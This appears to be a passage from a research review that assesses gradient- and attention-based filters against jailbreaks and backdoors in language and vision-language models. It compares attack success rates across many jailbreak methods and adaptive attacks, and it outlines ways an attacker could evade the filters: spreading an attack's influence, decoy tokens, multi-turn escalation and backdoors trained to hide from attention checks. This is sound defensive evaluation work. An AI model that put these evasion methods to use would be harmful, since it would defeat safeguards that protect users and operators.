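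The auditors tested only defenses that work without access to gradients, and they didn't adapt the prompts to the defense, so the audit supports only an indirect inference about gradient filters. If no small deletion would disarm a prompt, even a perfect ranking of its tokens fails. The audit makes it seem likely that many public jailbreaks survive small deletions at the end. But a gradient filter can remove tokens from anywhere, and Token Highlighter depends on how the model reacts to a weakened prompt, not on a checker's verdict, so it might do better on the same prompts.

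It might also make attacks more successful, because it changes the prompt that the model answers. In the same audit, SmoothLLM, which changes random characters, raised the attack success rate on Phi-4 from 24% to 38%. Pratap and colleagues suggest that the noise preserved the attack's meaning but disrupted the wording that would normally make the model refuse.

### Token Highlighter on different kinds of attack

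Token Highlighter's own results don't divide neatly into gibberish and fluent attacks. These are the ASRs on Vicuna, next to Hu and colleagues' results for erase-and-check:

| Attack | Source of the jailbreak text | No defense | Token Highlighter | Erase-and-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Gradient-based search | 87% | 14% | 23% |
| PAIR | A language model | 48% | 27% | 5% |
| TAP | A language model | 63% | 38% | 18% |
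| AutoDAN | A genetic algorithm | 89% | 1% | 74% |
| AIM | A person | 85% | 5% | 71% |
| Many-shot | Invented dialogues | 66% | 0% | 59% |

Token Highlighter almost completely stopped AutoDAN and AIM, which are both fluent, but lowered the success of PAIR and TAP by only about 40%. Erase-and-check showed nearly the opposite pattern. Length may be part of the reason. PAIR and TAP tend to state the harmful goal within a fairly short story, where a checker can recognize it. AIM and many-shot jailbreaking surround the request with a lot of other text, and Hu and colleagues let erase-and-check try at most 50 deletions, each of no more than a quarter of the prompt. (Its low figures for PAIR and TAP are less impressive given how much it also harmed ordinary answers.)

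Some fluent attacks tell the model to begin its reply with agreement, but this is unlikely to explain the whole pattern of which attacks Token Highlighter stops. The filter's loss measures how readily the model begins that way, so the instruction should score highly, and weakening it should make the attack fail. Yet all three TAP prompts that Hu and colleagues show contain such an instruction, and TAP was the attack that most often survived. The AIM template forbids refusals but doesn't tell the model to begin with agreement, and Token Highlighter stopped it almost every time. Three examples can't settle how common the instruction is in TAP prompts.

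How each attack was developed fits the results somewhat better. GCG and AutoDAN search for text that makes a particular reply more probable, and that reply typically begins with agreement. The many-shot prompts in these tests included GCG suffixes and a series of agreeable replies. All three therefore act on something close to what Token Highlighter's loss measures. PAIR and TAP instead revise their prompts using another model's rating of the reply, and that rating doesn't single out the opening words. AIM is the exception, since a person wrote it without optimizing any loss.

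The strongest evidence that the harm in PAIR and TAP prompts is spread across many tokens comes from tests where Token Highlighter weakened most of the prompt. When it shrank the embeddings of 75% of the tokens to 0.3 of their original size, PAIR still succeeded 17% of the time and TAP 23%, compared with 0% for AutoDAN and 1% for AIM. If only a few tokens carried the PAIR and TAP attacks, weakening three quarters of the prompt should nearly always have weakened those tokens. Bad rankings therefore can't be the main reason these attacks survived. The test is imperfect because a shrunken embedding still carries some information about its token.

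The low figures for AutoDAN and AIM don't prove that those attacks are local, either. When a quarter of the tokens were shrunk to 0.4 instead of 0.3, AutoDAN's success rate rose from 1% to 51%, a jump like the one described for AIM. This suggests that a long template can keep working under moderate damage, then fail abruptly when the damage increases slightly.

PAIR and TAP may also get past Token Highlighter because the model doesn't recognize what remains of the prompt as harmful. Self Reminder, the system prompt that tells the model to answer responsibly, lowered their ASRs to 16% and 18% on its own. Combined with Token Highlighter at a β of 0.3, it lowered them to 4% and 6%, compared with 27% and 38% for Token Highlighter alone. The reminder doesn't improve the choice of tokens, so it presumably helps by making the model more likely to refuse the weakened prompt.

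### How concentrated attacks are

Even within an optimized suffix, most tokens contribute to the effect. Mu, Ying and colleagues (2025) found in *Mask-GCG* that about 83% of the tokens had a high impact, and that on average only 7.5% of a 30-token suffix was unnecessary. This is compatible with locality, because a filter can still remove the suffix as a block. It may even make filtering easier, since removing a few tokens could be enough to stop an attack that needs most of them. That would explain why shrinking random tokens worked so well against GCG on Llama 2.

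An attack can involve many tokens and still depend on a single route inside the model. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) examined 1,000 successful jailbreaks by blocking the model's attention from the suffix to different parts of the text that follows. Blocking the connection to the chat-formatting tokens just before the reply made almost every attack fail, while blocking other connections did so only occasionally. The result held even when the reply was forced to begin with "Sure". So these suffixes do more than produce an agreeable opening, which is all that Token Highlighter's loss measures.

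The location of the important tokens also changes with depth. According to *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026), in the early layers the tokens that best explain a jailbreak's success are mostly in the user's instruction. By the middle layers, they are more often the formatting tokens after it, which a filter that edits the user's prompt can't delete.

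A filter based on token importance may most easily locate the attacks that would have failed anyway. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026), a failed attack's influence on the output came mostly from the added suffix, while a successful attack's influence came from a broader set of tokens. A related measure of how an attack reroutes information inside the model had a moderate correlation with success (0.46). The finding about where the influence came from rests on a few examples, so the pattern may not be general.

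A defense that restates a prompt depends less on the harm being confined to a few tokens than one that only deletes tokens. In *MIST*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2025) found that RID substantially lowered the success of every attack they tried, including fluent ones, and they attribute this to its tendency to return a prompt to its original wording. RID's extraction step is mainly responsible for that, and it also provided nearly all of the improvement in Li and colleagues' ablation. But restating doesn't always help. Semantic Smoothing, which rewrites prompts while trying to preserve their meaning, had an average ASR of 16.00% in the August audit, slightly worse than no defense. A rewrite that preserves a prompt's meaning also keeps any role-play in it, whereas RID asks the model to leave out everything except the question.

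### Harm that builds up over a conversation

The assumption that harm is confined to a few tokens is least plausible when an attacker splits a harmful goal across several messages. Each message can look ordinary, so deleting words from any of them leaves another ordinary message. Pratap and colleagues tested such attacks with a conversation monitor running. All six models gave harmful answers, in 5.0% to 75.7% of conversations. DeepSeek had the highest rate, although it had refused every single-message attack.

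*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) tests whether GradSafe, a gradient-based detector, can recognize such attacks. GradSafe pairs a prompt with an agreeable reply, computes the gradient with respect to some of the model's parameters, and measures how closely it matches the typical gradient for harmful prompts. Because GradSafe doesn't score or delete tokens, the results are only indirect evidence about token filters, but they do show whether gradients still contain a signal when the harm is spread out.

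Sheta and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation, where 0.5 is chance. They tested GradSafe on Llama 3.1 8B, using 537 attacks written by people and 2,000 real conversations for comparison. The AUC was 0.81 when GradSafe scored each user message separately and kept the highest score, but 0.74 when it scored all the user's messages together. They suggest that the harmless messages dilute the signal.

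GradSafe did much worse on Crescendo, an automated attack that starts with innocent questions and escalates gradually. On 149 successful attacks, the AUC was 0.50 for single messages, which is no better than chance, and 0.31 for groups of three, which means the attacks usually scored as less harmful than real conversations. Crescendo's messages are polite and formal, and the harmful content tends to appear in the model's replies, which the detector doesn't read.

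The choice of harmless conversations also made a large difference. With groups of three messages, the AUC for human-written attacks was 0.98 against artificial conversations about topics like cooking and travel, but 0.76 against real ones. A threshold that flagged 9% of the artificial conversations flagged 91% of the real ones.

On Qwen2.5 7B, the AUC for human-written attacks rose slightly with added context, from 0.56 for single messages to 0.59 for all the messages together. Dilution therefore can't fully explain the drop on Llama.

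## Do the filters hold against an attacker who knows how they work?

Most of the attack success rates so far come from attacks that weren't designed to beat the filter, so they show how well it stops existing prompts. Once a filter is in use, attackers can study it and keep changing their prompts until something works. An operator therefore needs to know how often an adaptive attacker can succeed, meaning one who knows the defense and designs the attack against it. Keeping the design secret is not a reliable defense, because designs leak and attackers can learn a lot by trial and error.

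### Lessons from image classifiers

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses for image classifiers, all from a single conference. Seven of them made the model's gradients useless to an attacker without removing the weakness that the gradients would have revealed. Athalye and colleagues used other ways to search for that weakness, and defeated six of the seven defenses completely and one partly.

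When an attack fails, either the defense works or the search for an input that beats it was poor. Athalye and colleagues list warning signs of a poor search, such as a success rate that doesn't rise when the attacker is allowed to change the image more.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen defenses. The designers had tried to test their defenses against adaptive attacks, but their tests missed the weak points.

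### Twelve defenses for language models

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) applied the same standard to twelve defenses for language models. Some target jailbreaks, and others target prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in material the model processes for someone else. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. With a benchmark's fixed attacks, for example, the rate was as low as 1% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% for MetaSecAlign. The table shows the success rates of adaptive attacks.

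| Type of defense | Defense | Adaptive ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive prompts | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Defensive prompts | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate classifiers | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| Separate classifiers | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden checks | MELON | 95% |
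| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel | Every attempt got through |

The attackers' effort mattered as well as their knowledge. Against MELON, an automated search succeeded 76% of the time without using knowledge of the defense, and 95% with full knowledge. Nasr and colleagues also held an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time. The team checked all the successful attacks by hand, so errors by an automated judge can't explain the results.

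None of the twelve defenses ranks tokens by gradient; RPO uses gradients, but only to write its defensive prompt. The study is therefore indirect evidence about gradient filters. Unlike most of these defenses, gradient filters alter the attacker's text before the model answers it, which could make an attack harder to design. But defenses of four quite different types failed after doing well on fixed attacks, so good results on fixed attacks are weak evidence for a gradient filter too.

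### What the filters' designers tested

Li and colleagues report no adaptive test of RID. Zheng and colleagues tested it independently, but apparently without tailoring an attack to it. RID gets nearly all of its protection from asking the model to restate the user's question, so the accuracy of the gradient ranking would hardly matter to an adaptive attacker. The attacker would mainly need a prompt whose restatement keeps the harmful request in a form that the model will answer.

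Hu and colleagues tested Token Highlighter against adaptive versions of GCG and TAP, which ran their searches against the model with the filter switched on. Success rates rose by about 10 percentage points for GCG and 4 for TAP on Vicuna, and by about 2 points for GCG and 1 for TAP on Llama 2. Hu and colleagues call the increases minor.

Adaptation raises the success rates only slightly in absolute terms, but these increases understate the risk. On Vicuna with the filter, GCG succeeded 14% of the time without adaptation and TAP 38%, so the adaptive rates are about 24% and 42%. An attacker who knows the filter would also choose the attack that works best against it, so the relevant rate is at least 42% rather than the 14.2% average over six attacks.

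The searches also looked for prompts that still worked after filtering, but did not specifically reward a misleading ranking, which is the filter's weak point. A search could find such a ranking by accident, as the search against MELON found a way past that defense. But GCG may be too weak for this. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient-based attacks on text unreliable because a small change of wording can have large and unpredictable effects, and they generally recommend methods that work directly with text. TAP is such a method, and it had the higher success rate.

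A later test by the same team gives a less favorable picture of the filter, even without an adaptive attacker. In *Attention Slipping*, Hu and colleagues collected jailbreak prompts that had all succeeded against undefended models, and then switched on Token Highlighter:

| Model | ASR with Token Highlighter |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 25% |

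The average is 48%. The researchers set β to 0.5 on every model so that the filter's success rate would be close to that of their new defense, and a lower β would probably have stopped more attacks. At this setting the filter did almost no harm to ordinary answers, with an average win rate of 82.9% compared with 83.2% without a defense. But about three quarters of these prompts still worked on the filtered Mistral model. The paper's adaptive test covers only the new defense.

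### Adaptive attacks on Gradient Token Masking

The most informative adaptive tests of a gradient filter used images. Zhang and colleagues tried three attacks on Gradient Token Masking (GTM), assuming that the attacker knew everything about it. One was designed to make the altered image depend less on the tokens that GTM would mask, and another ran the search for an altered image with GTM in place. The table shows the success rates for jailbreak images under two limits on how much each pixel could change, out of 256 levels.

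| Condition | Limit of 32 | Limit of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 82.7% | 68.2% |
| GTM, attacker ignores it | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| GTM, attack aimed at the ranking | 4.6% | 26.4% |
| GTM, search run with the filter in place | 19.1% | 31.8% |

At the larger limit, attackers who knew about the filter succeeded nearly a third of the time, up from zero for those who didn't. GTM still stopped slightly more than half of the attacks that would have worked without a defense, but that is a much smaller benefit than the near-zero rates in the main results suggest.

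Stronger optimization alone was less effective against the filter. At the limit of 32, Zhang and colleagues also tried two standard methods that are better at finding harmful images but don't account for GTM. With the filter on, these attacks succeeded 6% and 5% of the time.

The adaptive rates are best read as lower bounds. Raising the limit from 32 to 64 can't weaken the best possible attack, because every image allowed at 32 is also allowed at 64. Yet the success rate without a defense fell from 82.7% to 68.2%, one of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues describe. The search was evidently missing the best images even without a filter. The two adaptive attacks in the table also had only 1,000 steps each.

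The third approach replaced GTM's abrupt choice of tokens with a smooth approximation, which should have been easier to search through. The search made no real progress in 10,000 steps. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the approximation pulled it in a direction that conflicted with the attack. This may be true, but we would also expect the search to fail if the filter merely made the gradients hard to follow, as many early image defenses did.

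### Can an attack hide its influence?

Defenders can plausibly expect adaptive attacks to fail, because an attack has to influence the output and should therefore show up in any measure of influence. An attacker who reduces that influence to avoid detection should also weaken the attack.

In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) make this argument for CleanSight, a defense that uses attention instead of gradients. It protects vision-language models against backdoors that a visual trigger activates. CleanSight first checks whether the image draws an unusual amount of attention compared with the text. If so, it blocks the image tokens that receive the most attention.

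CleanSight was tested against an attacker who controlled the model's fine-tuning and tried three ways of training the backdoor to avoid the defense, each with three kinds of trigger. In seven of the nine combinations, CleanSight reduced the attack's success rate to zero, and the highest remaining rate was 7.4%. The paper concludes that an attacker can't fully hide the shift in attention without destroying the backdoor.

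The results support a weaker conclusion. In six of the nine combinations, the modified backdoor still worked more than 97% of the time when CleanSight was off, so trying to hide it from CleanSight had barely weakened it. But the attempt to hide it still failed. That could be because there is a fundamental limit on hiding, or because the training methods weren't good enough. The AttnTrace experiments on text had a similar result and leave the same question open.

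CleanSight also has an advantage over the gradient filters because it can block any number of tokens. It blocks every image token whose attention exceeds 0.0001. The model in these tests represents a picture with 576 tokens. If a backdoor spread 10% of the model's attention evenly over all of them, each would receive about 0.00017, and CleanSight would block the whole picture. GTM would still mask only 5% of the tokens, and Token Highlighter would weaken only a quarter of a prompt.

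Even if an attack must influence the output to work, a filter may not find it. The gradient only approximates influence, and it can be near zero for a token that matters, for example when the output has saturated. The attacker also doesn't have to lower the attack's score. If the filter selects a fixed number of tokens, it will miss the attack when enough other tokens score higher. *Adversarial Decoys* (Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and Buttazzo, 2026) showed this for attention-based defenses of image classifiers. Separate decoy patches drew the high attention scores away from the real attack and left much of its effect intact.

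Even a perfect ranking may not stop an attack if the filter deletes a fixed share of tokens. Suppose the tokens' influences add up, and an attack works if its total influence after filtering is at least 1. If the attack relies on a few tokens, the filter can remove all of its influence. But if the influence is spread equally across the whole prompt, deleting the top quarter of tokens leaves 75% of it, so the attack needs a total of only 1/0.75, or about 1.33, before filtering to succeed.

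| Filter action | Share of evenly spread influence left | Total influence the attack needs |
|---|---|---|
| Delete 25% of tokens | 75% | 1.33 |
| Shrink 25% of tokens to 0.3 | 82.5% | 1.21 |
| Mask 5% of tokens | 95% | 1.05 |

Real models are not additive, and an attacker may be unable to spread an attack so evenly. Token Highlighter stopped almost all of the AutoDAN prompts, which are long and fluent, so length alone doesn't protect an attack. But the example does show that even if an attack must have influence, a filter with a small budget may not be able to remove enough of it.

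How much a filter can miss and still stop an attack depends on the attack. In one of CleanSight's ablations, Zhang, Yang and colleagues blocked a random 90% of the image tokens instead of the ones with the most attention. The backdoors still worked at least 98% of the time, presumably because a small part of the trigger was enough. A filter would have to find nearly all of such a trigger. The altered images in the GTM study were less robust, since masking one short run of tokens in the right place could make them fail.

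### When a gradient filter is likely to fail

A gradient filter is likely to fail under four conditions. The evidence for them varies, and most of the direct evidence comes from work on images.

| Condition | Status for gradient filters | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The attack's influence extends well beyond the filter's budget | Partly demonstrated for images, inferred for text | The attack aimed at GTM's ranking reached 26.4% |
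| The gradient doesn't register the influence | Demonstrated for images, inferred for text | Attacks whose replies begin in an ordinary way |
| Harmless tokens outrank the attack | Inferred | Decoys against attention-based defenses |
| The remaining text still looks innocent | Inferred | PAIR and TAP prompts, and the 2026 audit of erase-and-check |

Zhang and colleagues only partly demonstrated the first condition, because they measured whether the attack succeeded, not whether its influence had spread to more tokens. The obvious remedy is to increase the masking budget, but when they masked more than 5% of the image tokens, the success rate of ordinary attacks hardly fell any further and performance on harmless tasks got worse. They therefore chose a budget suited to attackers who don't take the filter into account.

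A better score can catch some influence that the gradient misses. UltraBreak, a recent jailbreak that uses images, succeeded 71.5% of the time without a defense, 13.1% when the filter used the gradient of the first reply token, and 7.9% when it used GTM's score. But nobody designed UltraBreak to defeat GTM, and an attacker who targeted GTM's score might find another kind of influence that it misses.

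Research on manipulated explanations makes the third condition plausible for text, since replacing a few words can rearrange a classifier's gradient scores. But a jailbreak would have to rearrange the scores and still get a harmful answer, and no one has demonstrated both together against a gradient filter on a chat model.

The fourth condition is the hardest to fix by improving the filter, because the model or another safeguard has to detect the harm in what remains.

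### A filter as one layer among several

A filter that a determined attacker can defeat may still be worth having. Nasr and colleagues consider separate classifiers limited but useful, because they stop some unsophisticated attacks. Many people who try jailbreaks copy a published prompt. A gradient filter could stop some of these attempts and make a skilled attacker spend more time or money.

Some layers also work better together. On Vicuna, the average success rate was 73.0% without a defense, 42.7% with the Self Reminder system prompt and 14.2% with Token Highlighter. If each defense stopped the same share of attacks whether or not the other was present, the two together would leave about

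73.0% × (42.7/73.0) × (14.2/73.0) ≈ 8.3%.

Hu and colleagues measured 2.3%, so each defense seems to make the other more effective. But the combination probably harms ordinary answers too much for use in a general assistant. The calculation also applies only to attackers who ignore the defenses. An adaptive attacker searches for prompts that pass every layer at once, and Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still got past several safeguards combined.

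Running a filter only on suspicious inputs, as CleanSight does, would reduce the harm to ordinary users. When Zhang, Yang and colleagues removed CleanSight's detection step, so that it blocked tokens in every image, the score on harmless questions fell from 62.6 to 52.5 in one test. With detection, the score was almost the same as without any defense. Token Highlighter and GTM have no detection step and alter every input. Adding one would give the attacker another component to fool, but a mistake in the ranking would no longer affect most harmless prompts.

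The computing requirements are probably not a serious obstacle. Hu and colleagues estimate that Token Highlighter needs about twice as much graphics memory as an undefended model, but this includes gradients for all the model's weights, and the filter needs only the gradients for the input. GTM, which also needs only input gradients, raised measured memory use from 15.7 to 17.0 gibibytes, or about 8%.
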